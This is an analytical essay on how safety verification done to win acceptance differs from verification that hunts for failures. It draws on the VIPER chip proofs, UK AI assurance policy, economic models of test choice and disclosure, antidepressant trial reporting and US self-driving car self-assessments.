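# When safety verification is done to win acceptance rather than to find failures

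## Two purposes of verification

Verification means checking, by test, proof, measurement or inspection, whether a system has a stated property, for example whether a car stops within a given distance or a chatbot refuses to help make a nerve agent. Engineers do it to find faults while there is still time to fix them. Companies and governments also do it so that customers, regulators and people exposed to the product, such as pedestrians, will accept it. The same tests usually serve both purposes, but a test can persuade people that a product is safe and still miss a fault that harms them. The people who choose the tests also often have a stake in the results.

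Assurance is verification together with the communication of its results to people who must decide whether to rely on the system. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a paper from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines it in almost the same way, as tools and techniques to "measure, evaluate, and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". One form of communication is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Self-driving companies in the United States may publish a voluntary safety self-assessment at the road safety regulator's invitation.

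Verification is acceptance-seeking when its sponsors judge its success by whether the audience comes to trust, permit or buy the system. It is failure-seeking, or adversarial, when they judge it by the faults it finds and the testers gain from finding them. Calling verification acceptance-seeking does not imply dishonesty, and every test involved may be sound. The two kinds differ in four choices that all testers have to make.

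The two purposes can lead people to test different properties. Someone looking for failures starts from the ways the system could hurt people and works back to a measurement, even an awkward one. Someone seeking acceptance has a reason to prefer a property that a company can demonstrate to outsiders cheaply and persuasively, whether or not it matters most for safety.

How much to test depends on the power required, meaning the probability that the test detects a fault that is present. Suppose a fault occurs at random in an average of one run in 10,000. A thousand runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it, and it takes roughly 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Most campaigns of a thousand runs could therefore truthfully report "no failures in a thousand runs", which sounds good and takes a thirtieth as many runs.

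Testers also have to decide when to stop. If they want acceptance, they can stop once the audience is content, but a search for failures has no such natural end. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), quotes a maxim from computer science that testing programs is a good way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A team that waited until testing showed there were no bugs would never ship anything, so in practice it stops when more effort no longer finds much or the money runs out. Someone then decides whether to publish just a headline result that a busy reader will remember, or to include the faults, the assumptions and the parts that nobody checked.

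### The VIPER microprocessor

VIPER (verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability) was a late-1980s chip from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott of RSRE wanted a processor fit for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. Ordinary testing could not show that a chip was fit for such uses, because even a modest chip has far too many combinations of inputs and internal states to try them all. So they kept the design very simple, made the chip halt when it detected an error, and set out to prove mathematically that the circuit met its specification.

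According to MacKenzie, Cullyer worried about computers causing a catastrophe. The team also used formal methods "to satisfy certification authorities" that the processor was correct, as it wrote in its main paper at the end of 1986. That year, a Cabinet Office advisory council suggested that proof should eventually become mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

A direct proof that the circuit met its specification was not feasible in the 1980s, so the team described VIPER at four levels of increasing detail. The top level describes how each instruction changes the chip's memory and registers. The major-state machine breaks an instruction into phases, such as fetching it or reading memory. The block model shows the main components, including the arithmetic unit, and how they connect. The gate-level design is the circuit from which manufacturers make the chip.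 If the circuit implements the block model, and the block model implements the top level, then the circuit does what the specification requires.

RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to do the upper part of the work with a theorem prover, a program that makes every logical step explicit. NASA later commissioned a Texas firm, Computational Logic, to review the whole chain. The firm's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) found only one link complete.

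| Link | What the researchers did | State in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Cohn's machine-checked proof, with more than a million steps | Complete |
| Top level to block model | Cohn's partial proof, with more than seven million steps | Unfinished |
| Block model to gate-level design | RSRE's simulations, with more than 6,000 chosen input patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |
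| Gate-level design to physical chip | Tests of actual chips | Beyond the reach of proof |

The finished proof established less than its length suggests. Cullyer had already proved this link by hand in three weeks. Cohn's version took six person-months and overturned the hand proof, because the major-state description contained errors. In one of them, the processor checked the previous instruction for legality instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips did not have these errors, because the major-state machine was created only for the proof and was not part of the design. Both descriptions represent the arithmetic unit by the same unevaluated expression, so the proof did not show whether VIPER could add. Cohn (1987) stated the proof's limit in the subtitle of *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, "the first level". Much less formal simulation work at RSRE, not the proof,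 caught errors in the early circuit designs.

The top-level specification had a larger gap. It covered the ordinary cycle of fetching and executing instructions, but left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when memory fails to respond in time. Halting on a memory failure was one of the features that made VIPER suitable for dangerous work, and no proof against this specification could cover it. The omission can be explained without a marketing motive. According to Brock and Hunt, the RSRE scientists knew about it but did not feel confident about extending their method to cover it. They proved what their method could handle, which was some way from what a nuclear engineer would most want to know.

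Other limits would have remained even with every link complete. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), argued that no one can prove a chip or an intention correct. Proof relates one written description to another, and either may misrepresent what the designers wanted or what the factory made. While turning RSRE's block diagram into logic, Cohn swapped two line names, derived plausible-looking results from the mistake, and noticed it only later, by chance. The proof work also came too late to shape the product, since the chips had been built and were being advertised before Cohn started on the block model. Cohn guessed, as a non-expert, that this sort of abstract correctness still contributed little to reliability compared with staff training, mechanical parts and much else.

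The advertisements had none of this caution. Charter Technologies, a small English firm that licensed parts of VIPER from the ministry, promoted the chip as having "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another promotional article presented the gate-level design as proven. Cohn replied that one could call this "a false claim", and warned that the word "verified" must not "confer a false sense of security". Cohn had already given up on the block model in May 1988, because finishing it meant much more work for a "dwindling research interest". Selling the chip before the proof was finished and abandoning the proof were both understandable decisions, but they left no one with both the means and a motive to complete the chain.

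VIPER sold badly, though not mainly because of the proof. Buyers preferred familiar chips, even ones with known bugs, and many found VIPER too simple and slow. In January 1991 Charter took the Ministry of Defence to the High Court, complaining among other things that VIPER had been misrepresented as proved. The ministry contested this, but Charter went into liquidation before the hearing, so no judge had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. That May, the MP Tam Dalyell asked in Parliament about the ministry's "premature" announcements. The minister, Kenneth Carlisle, replied that the chip "was verified by the best methods available" and that no one had found an error in its design (Hansard 1991). He added that the ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical system of its own.

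The ministry's side had reasonable arguments. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, pointed out that if only fully formal derivations count as proofs, then most of mathematics is unproven. This is a fair point about the word "proof", but none of the proof attempts had addressed the resets and timeouts. Brock and Hunt, whose firm was developing its own formally proven processor, accepted that engineers had verified VIPER in the traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checks. When MacKenzie wrote, nobody had found a bug in the chips. RSRE had also put the design in the public domain and paid for Cohn's work, which is largely how the gaps came to light. The wish to satisfy certifiers seems to have led engineers to check the chip unusually well, but also led sellers to claim more for it than anyone had shown.

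### Assurance as a route to adoption

With VIPER, one has to infer the wish for acceptance from a phrase in a technical paper and some sales material, but sometimes a government states it openly. In the foreword to DSIT's 2024 paper, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote "My ambition is to drive adoption of AI", and in the same sentence called for safe and responsible development with widely shared benefits. The paper presents assurance as a way of "unlocking widespread adoption in both the private and public sectors" and as an industry worth growing in its own right. The executive summary gives figures for the industry's size (524 firms, about 12,600 employees, £1.01 billion in current value and perhaps £6.53 billion by 2035) but none for the number of faults found.

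There is a good argument for trying to raise confidence in AI. AI systems can be biased, invade privacy or misdiagnose a patient, and the people who depend on them mostly cannot inspect them, so they are right to want evidence first. Without it, they may avoid systems that would help them or trust ones that will not. DSIT also recognised that the source of the evidence matters. Members of the public in its focus groups would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer, and one participant asked for "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". The department concluded that Britain needed independent assurance firms. If confidence follows good evidence, then a policy of raising confidence will require producing that evidence, and adoption will increase as a result.

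DSIT's own research gives some reason to doubt that confidence follows good evidence. It found that most buyers of assurance want to limit damage to their reputation. The public looks for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a kitemark (a British quality mark), and DSIT thought that supplying these could build trust effectively. It could, but a kitemark reassures people just as well when the tests behind it are weak, at least until something goes wrong. DSIT acknowledged that no infrastructure yet existed to check the quality of assurance services, and cited a World Privacy Forum finding that 38% of the AI governance tools the Forum had assessed mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) added that firms under audit may be unwilling to share the information an auditor needs. The department's near-term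 remedy was to build a profession, starting with a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics.

The emphasis on adoption has, if anything, grown. In June 2026 ministers announced a package that included assurance, and techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026) connects the package with the aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that if Britons are to benefit from AI, "they need to be able to trust it". Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026) reported that by late July the new Burnham government had decided to close DSIT. That leaves it unclear who will run the programme.

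Britain also pays people to look for failures. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release and has identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. A tester in this position can examine a model as adversarially as it likes, but it still depends on the developer's goodwill.

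### Two hypotheses

Developers who verify a system to win acceptance may focus on properties that are easy to demonstrate rather than those that matter most for safety. If so, they would probably test and publicise what is easy to show, leave harder questions open, and learn of serious failures from accidents or outsiders.

The rival hypothesis is that seeking acceptance disciplines developers, because failures destroy trust. A company that depends on its reputation would then test harder and disclose more than the law requires. MacKenzie gives a small example from the calculator trade. Texas Instruments questioned the accuracy of Hewlett-Packard's calculators, and Hewlett-Packard replied that its rival's machines produced more anomalies. A Hewlett-Packard executive then saw an advantage in extending the company's lead, and hired William Kahan, a Berkeley professor known for finding and publicising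 errors in computer arithmetic, to help design the next generation. It probably helped that customers could easily see the faults. A single compound-interest problem, run on four types of calculator, gave answers from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18, whereas very few customers could have checked a proof with a million steps.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same company, for different properties. Motive will rarely settle which one holds, because outsiders can seldom observe it and the same act can fit more than one motive. A researcher who had reached the limits of a method would have left memory timeouts out of VIPER's specification, and so would a salesman who wanted an easy proof. Outsiders can observe which property a developer tested, how hard it tested, when it stopped and what it published. They can then compare those choices with the failures found later and with who found them.

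## Why seeking acceptance can change what is tested

### A weak test and a strong test

Suppose a developer has built a system with a 20% chance of a serious flaw and can put it through one of two tests before release. The weak test passes 99% of sound systems and 90% of flawed ones, so its power is only 10%. The strong test passes 95% of sound systems and 20% of flawed ones, which gives it a power of 80%. Neither is a sham, since both fail flawed systems more often than sound ones. In a batch of 1,000 such systems, 800 would be sound and 200 flawed, with these results:

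| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems that pass | 792 | 760 |
| Flawed systems that pass | 180 | 40 |
| Chance of a pass | 97.2% | 80% |
| Chance of a flaw after a pass | 18.5% (180 of 972) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Chance of a flaw after a fail | 71.4% (20 of 28) | 80% (160 of 200) |

A developer who gains only from a pass will choose the weak test, because systems almost always pass it. That pass is weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 18.5%. Someone whose job is to find faults will choose the strong test, which catches 160 of the 200 flawed systems, compared with 20 for the weak test.

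People who have to live with the system will usually want the strong test too. If developers scrap whatever fails, the strong test removes another 140 flawed systems, but also 32 more sound ones. People are still better off overall if the harm from a flawed system is more than about 23% of the benefit from a sound one. A film recommender might not meet that condition, but a car surely would.

A rigorous test can still be weak. If it measures a property that has little to do with the flaw, it produces the same sort of pass rates as a sloppy test. Cohn's proof about VIPER, for instance, could not have detected a mishandled memory timeout.

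So far the audience has seen only the word "pass". Suppose it also knows the pass rates of both tests and accepts a system only if the chance of a flaw is 10% or less. It will then reject any system that has passed only the weak test, so the developer has to use the strong one and settle for an 80% chance of acceptance. Knowing the pass rates is not enough if the audience is too lenient. If it tolerated a 19% chance of a flaw, it would reject an untested system but accept one that had passed the weak test, and the developer would go back to the weak test.

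Even the audience with the 10% limit does not get the best test available. If the developer could loosen the strong test until it let through 42% of flawed systems, a pass would still bring the risk down to 10%, and the chance of passing would rise from 80% to 84%. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole found a similar pattern in a 2006 model of technology standards. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) reports their finding that a technology's sponsor prefers the certifier most biased in its favour, so long as users will still adopt what that certifier approves. This is one reason to worry about auditors paid by the firms they audit.

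Gill and Sgroi reach a different result for a firm that can change its price after a public test. They call a test tougher if both good and bad products are more likely to fail it, and they assume that buyers know how tough it is. The firm then does best with either the toughest or the softest test available. It picks the toughest when buyers start out sceptical and have little information of their own, because a pass then changes their minds the most. Many new technologies face buyers like that, so some firms seeking acceptance may well choose hard tests.

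Audiences can also respond by degrees, for instance by paying in proportion to the chance that a system is sound. The weak test then gives the developer a 97.2% chance of a price of 81.5 (out of 100) and a 2.8% chance of 28.6, for an average of 80. The strong test gives an 80% chance of 95 and a 20% chance of 20, which also averages 80. An untested system would fetch the same price. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that this equality holds generally when the seller's choice of test is public. An informed audience of this kind removes the developer's reason to prefer the weak test without giving it a reason to prefer the strong one. If tests cost money, the developer would rather run none.

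### Reporting only the passes

A developer can also weaken verification by running several decent tests and publishing selectively. Suppose a flawed system passes each of four independent tests half the time. It fails all four only one time in sixteen (0.5⁴), so it passes at least one 94% of the time. If the developer publishes one pass and omits the other results, four tests with a power of 50% each become a single test with a power of 6%. If the developer had to publish all four results and the audience required four passes, the same tests would have a combined power of 94%.

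Suppose sound systems pass each test 95% of the time and the chance of a flaw is again 20% before testing. If the developer reports a pass, an audience that believes it ran only one test will put the chance of a flaw at about 12%. If the developer in fact ran four tests and chose a pass to report, the chance is 19%, barely lower than before testing. Four passes out of four would have lowered it to about 2%. Every statement in the misleading report is true, and the individual tests are no worse than those in an honest report.

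The 94% figure depends on the tests being independent. Four tests that look for the same symptom will tend to pass or fail together, so a flawed system has fewer chances of a lucky pass. The developer can best increase those chances by varying the tests, the versions of the system or the ways of scoring it, all of which are also normal in honest research.

### Effort and measurement

The developer in these examples chooses between finished tests, but most of the choice happens earlier, when a company decides what its engineers will work on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard economic model of this problem. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they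 can focus on the basic skills in the exam.

In one version of the model, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder divides a single stock of effort between speed and care, and will willingly put in some effort without a bonus. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort into speed, because an hour of care is just as tiring and earns no bonus. If a job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus. The builder then puts in the effort they are willing to give without one, and divides it as the homeowner asks.

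Most pairs of tasks compete less completely than this. For the simple case in which the measurement of one task is exact and the other task cannot be measured at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of measured work reduces to

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder unmeasured work becomes as the worker does more measured work, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less for measured work than it is worth. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more.

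Verification done to win acceptance rewards a safety team for satisfying its audience. If approval depends on a published figure, such as a score on an AI safety benchmark, the team will tend to put its limited time into that figure, even if nobody on the team is cynical. That leaves less time for work that outsiders cannot see, such as thinking up new ways for the system to fail.

The best reply to this argument is that C₁₂ may be negative. Preparing a demonstration can uncover faults that no one set out to demonstrate, and Cohn found errors in the description of VIPER's phases while attempting a persuasive proof. Whether the visible and invisible parts of safety work help or hinder each other probably depends on the technology.

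Regulators cannot copy the homeowner's fixed fee, since that would mean accepting systems whatever the results. Another remedy from Holmstrom and Milgrom fits better. They find that an employer who can divide tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. For a developer, this would mean a separate fault-finding team whose pay does not depend on the published figures.

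The evidence cited for the model comes from outside safety engineering. In studies of the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This fits the model but doesn't show how strongly safety engineers respond to the same pressures.

### Silence as bad news

The main argument against this line of thought is that a sceptical audience can defeat selective reporting by assuming the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with a seller of boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least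 six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Sellers with any apples therefore reveal the exact number. Economists call this chain of reasoning unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has any number of facts about a product and can conceal them but not misstate them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never leave the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses what to reveal cannot be too optimistic on average. Since the buyer's opinion is never too low, and is not too high on average, it must be right every time.

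The argument applies to the power of tests as well as their results. A developer who had used the strong test would say so and publish its pass rates, so silence about the test would suggest the developer had used the weak one. Developers seeking acceptance would then disclose everything, even if no law required it.

Milgrom and Grossman state several conditions that the result needs, and some of them fail when outsiders do not know what tests the developer ran.

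| Condition | When outsiders do not know what tests the developer ran |
|---|---|
| The seller does not lie | Can still hold, since every published pass may be true |
| Buyers can check claims at little or no cost | May hold for a published result, but fails for the claim that there are no others |
| Buyers know that the seller has the information | Fails, because the developer may never have run the test |
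| Buyers can detect withholding | Fails, because they cannot count the missing results |
| Buyers can take in everything the seller reports | Not affected, though long technical reports strain it |
| Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing | Still possible, but it now penalises developers who have nothing to hide |

Milgrom calls the assumption about checking "extreme", since it requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the results. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This does the buyer no great harm as long as the buyer knows how many results exist, but a buyer who doesn't know can't tell four passes out of four from four out of forty.

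The third condition is probably the most important. DeMarzo and colleagues credit Ronald Dye, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon, with showing in the 1980s that unravelling stops partway if the seller might have no information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never got a result from the strong test, perhaps for lack of time. Developers who pass publish the result, and the others say nothing. An audience that understands this will put the chance of a flaw at 30% when a developer is silent, because most silent developers have no result. It would put the chance at 80% if a developer admitted to failing. Silence is still bad news, but admitting a failure would be much worse, so developers who fail will keep quiet.

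The freedom to hide failures can even push a developer towards the strong test. Suppose the audience expects the weak test, pays in proportion to the chance that the system is sound, and learns which test the developer used only when the developer publishes a result. With the same 50% chance of no result, a developer who publishes nothing gets about 79. A developer who secretly switches to the strong test gets 95 for a pass and still gets 79 after hiding a failure. The average is about 85, compared with 80 for the weak test. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, sellers in this position choose the more informative and more reliable test.

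They also find that the pressure is limited. A seller gains only by being distinguishable from those who stay silent, so most tests are likely to be simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. In their model, a regulator could make prices more informative by raising the minimum standard. The favourable part of the result also depends on readers knowing how powerful a published test is. If they give the same credit to any pass, a developer is better off with a weak test.

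### Two records of the same drug trials

Selection is hard to measure because the results left out are usually unavailable. Antidepressant trials are an exception. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), say in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, searched medical journals for 74 trials that the FDA had reviewed, which covered 12 approved drugs and 12,564 patients.

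| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Journal article agrees with the FDA | Journal article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the journal articles, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's data. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was also about a third larger in the articles, at 0.41 standard deviations against 0.31 in the FDA's data. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the main measure chosen in advance had shown no significant benefit. Nine of them left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a favorable result.

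The same trials thus produced different records for an audience that knew what tests existed and one that did not, roughly as one would expect from the conditions for unravelling. This difference does not prove that the companies were to blame, because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had withheld the bad results or journals had rejected them. The comparison also concerns efficacy rather than safety, and it measures selection among finished trials rather than the choice of easy trials to run. Even in the FDA's complete data, the drugs worked better than placebo on average.

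The gap has since narrowed. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 trials without a positive result, journals had reported 7 in line with the FDA's judgement. For the older trials, by their count, the figure was 4 of 37. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

In the meantime, leading medical journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had required many trials to be registered and their results reported. These rules let outsiders see which results are missing, so they provide the conditions that had been absent. Turner and colleagues think the rules played a major part, though they add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect without them. The sample is also small, with only four drugs.

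### Reputation and later failures

In the examples so far, the developer benefits from a pass, and the flaw has no later consequences for the developer. Real companies, however, usually hope to make future sales. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, based a model of product quality on this. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers expect future prices to exceed the cost of producing one more unit, and they keep quality high to avoid losing those profits.

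The two tests show how large the threat has to be. Suppose the developer gains G from releasing a system, and loses L if the system is flawed and the flaw comes to light, which happens for a share v of flawed systems. On average, the weak test is then worth 0.972G − 0.18vL to the developer, and the strong test 0.80G − 0.04vL. The strong test is the better choice when vL is more than about 1.23 times G. L must therefore be more than about 1.23 times G if every flaw comes to light, and more than about 12 times G if only one in ten does.

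This assumes that a failed system is a total loss, but engineers can often repair one. If the developer can fix or clear any failed system at a cost of c and then release it in sound condition, the strong test is better when vL exceeds 1.23 times c. A repair before launch may cost a small fraction of what the launch is worth, so even a modest risk of exposure can make it worth looking hard for faults. In that case, a developer who wants only to win and keep acceptance will choose the same test as one who is looking for failures.

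Buyers do not need to understand the tests for a warranty to work. Grossman points out that it is hard to check how well a car is built but easy to notice when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a claim about quality. In Grossman's model, buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them. A company that has promised to pay for failures has a direct reason to find them before buyers do.

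All of this depends on people noticing the failure and tracing it to the product. Customers can see a wrong answer on a calculator's display, but they may never blame a chip that mishandles a memory fault once in several years. The size of the failure also matters. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so an accident that causes losses of ten times that amount counts for no more in its calculations than one that just bankrupts it.

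## The US voluntary safety self-assessment for self-driving cars

When self-driving cars began to appear on American roads, the federal government relied on companies' concern for their reputation to make them explain their safety measures. In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, invited developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA). NHTSA could still act against defective vehicles, but no company had to publish an assessment, or wait for federal approval of one, before putting a self-driving car on a public road.

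### What NHTSA asked for

The guidance behind the scheme, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, covers 12 safety elements. Several concern the driving itself, such as the roads, speeds and weather the system can handle, how it detects and responds to objects, and what it does when something goes wrong (its fallback). The others include crashworthiness, cybersecurity, data recording and consumer education. The Obama administration's 2016 version also included privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* supported dropping these three, and said of ethics that there was no consensus on the right framework.

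NHTSA's engineering advice was fairly demanding. It encouraged developers to analyse hazards, test each subsystem as well as the whole vehicle, and keep records that made every design choice traceable. It asked them to publish much less. For each element, a company could state that it had considered the element during development or that it did not apply. NHTSA also hoped for "concise information" on how the company was dealing with the element. The agency set no pass mark, saying that "no single standard exists" for judging a company's methods, and let companies choose the tests, the format and the amount of detail.

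NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* gives a worked example of one element, crashworthiness, for a fictitious four-seat vehicle. It suggests summarizing the crash simulations, physical tests and benchmarks, but has no line for the results. Crashworthiness was also a convenient choice because federal standards already set tests for it, but none for how well a self-driving system drives.

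NHTSA openly stated that the assessments were meant partly to win public acceptance. They would show the public that companies were considering safety, working with the Department of Transportation, setting norms for their industry and "building public trust, acceptance, and confidence through transparent testing and deployment". They would also let companies "showcase their approach to safety" without revealing trade secrets. The public saw only the companies' descriptions of the testing.

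That description was cheap to produce. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about renewing the scheme, estimates the work at about 600 hours, or $70,596 in labour. A company with a poor system could afford that as easily as one with a good system, so publishing a description did little to help readers tell them apart.

### What companies published

Waymo, Google's sister company, published the first assessment later in 2017. Its motive matched NHTSA's, as its post announcing the report said the safety benefits would arrive only if self-driving vehicles were "trusted by all". Waymo later issued a new edition, the *Waymo Safety Report* (2020). BMW's assessment instead covered a system that drives on motorways but can ask the human to take over. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*,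 written during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes it as one of the most thorough posted up to then.

Fallback is a good element to compare, because it covers the moments when the system can no longer drive normally.

| Document | Claim about fallback | Method | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo 2017, in Waymo's own summary | The car has backups for steering, braking, power and computing, and checks itself for faults thousands of times a second | Road, track and simulator testing in general | None | None |
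| Waymo 2020 | The car detects faults, collisions and unsafe conditions, then pulls over or stops | Scenario tests, including component failures and stops where the car cannot leave its lane | None | None |
| BMW, as Eno describes it | The driver has "several seconds" to take over | Studies with people new to automated driving | No exact handover time | None, though BMW admits that it needs more research |

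The 2020 report explains the design in some depth. It describes seven kinds of backup, including a second computer that runs all the time and can stop the car if the first one fails. The report says how the car should behave after a fault, but not how many times Waymo induced a fault or how often the car then failed to stop safely.

Waymo's chapter on testing follows the same pattern. The company reports thousands of crash-avoidance tests on its private track, more than 15 billion simulated miles, and more than 20 million miles on public roads, up from 3.5 million in 2017. It lists 47 driving skills that it tests, including "detect and respond to school buses", but gives no pass rate for any. These totals measure how much testing Waymo did, but without knowing what would have counted as a failure, a reader cannot estimate how likely the tests were to reveal a problem. Waymo has since published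 crash statistics, but NHTSA's format does not call for them.

Waymo's report does describe one clear failure. In 2012 its engineers tested a motorway system that needed a driver ready to take over immediately, and found that drivers trusted it too much and stopped watching the road properly. The finding is valuable and directly relevant to products like BMW's. It was also easy for Waymo to publish, because it had abandoned that approach and used the finding to explain why its cars do without a driver.

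Nobody outside the company had to check the text, and the 2020 report contains inconsistencies that a reviewer would have queried. It describes the same test track once as 91 acres with more than 20,000 simulation scenarios developed there, and once as 113 acres with more than 40,000. The smaller figures are probably left over from an earlier edition and do no harm.

*Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (Laing, 2018) found that a year after the invitation, only General Motors and Ford had joined Waymo in publishing an assessment, while 55 companies had permits to test self-driving cars in California. Honda had no plan to publish one in the near future. Federal officials had argued that polls showing public unease should push carmakers to reassure people, and in one such poll 69% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless vehicles. If wanting acceptance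 reliably led companies to disclose, there would probably be more than three reports. But many of the other companies were only testing, so they had no passengers to win over yet.

By October 2024, 27 of the 59 developers that NHTSA could identify had published a self-assessment in some form, though two had only a web page and four had links that no longer worked. NHTSA did not know of any that had updated a full assessment, although Waymo had done so in 2020. As of August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page listed 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz. NHTSA had removed nine more because their links were dead: Argo AI, AutoX, Local Motors, Locomation, Lyft, Robomart, Starsky Robotics, TuSimple and Uber. BMW is on neither list.

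The index only links to the companies' own websites, so an assessment can disappear when the company that published it closes or leaves the business. This makes it harder to compare what a company promised with what its cars later did.

### Critics and replies

The best-known criticism came when only Waymo had published an assessment. In Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, John Simpson, who ran the advocacy group's privacy and technology project, said that Waymo's document "reads more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment", but added that "at least they've done something". After GM and Ford published their reports, Simpson told Laing that the problem was the lack of real standards for what an assessment should contain. None of the three reports showed which tests the cars had passed.

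The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a more precise criticism when NHTSA proposed to renew the scheme in October 2024. IIHS was pleased that the assessments would continue, but pointed out that NHTSA did not ask companies for any plan to share data with independent evaluators, who could then "validate or contradict safety claims". It wanted each company to state how and where it would publish data on its crashes and on how much its vehicles had driven. This would have changed the scheme considerably. Companies could still have chosen their own tests, but outsiders could have checked their claims against what happened on the road.

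Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, said that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". The NTSB had already recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them continually. NHTSA thanked both commenters and changed nothing, explaining that the renewal covered only the collection of information under the 2017 guidance, not revisions to the guidance itself. That may be right procedurally, but it does not answer either criticism.

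Some states may consider the assessments when deciding whether to issue permits for self-driving cars, according to NHTSA's renewal notice. An official who does so is using them as evidence, whatever NHTSA intended. The scheme's defenders can reply that the assessments were never meant as proof, since NHTSA stated in 2017 that they should not be exhaustive and its index carries a warning that inclusion is not an endorsement. They can also argue that a VSSA needs no test results, just as a company's annual report needs no receipts. But shareholders can rely on an annual report because an auditor has seen the receipts, and a VSSA has no auditor.

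Another reply is that the assessments improved. Eno found that later ones generally contained more information and supplementary material, and praised BMW's for plain language about the driver's responsibilities. But BMW never said how many seconds a driver would get to take over, which is probably what a buyer most needs to know. Eno noted that no other company had specified a handover procedure either. BMW was still researching the question, so it may have had no figure to give. The improvement seems real, but it was mostly that companies described their systems more fully.

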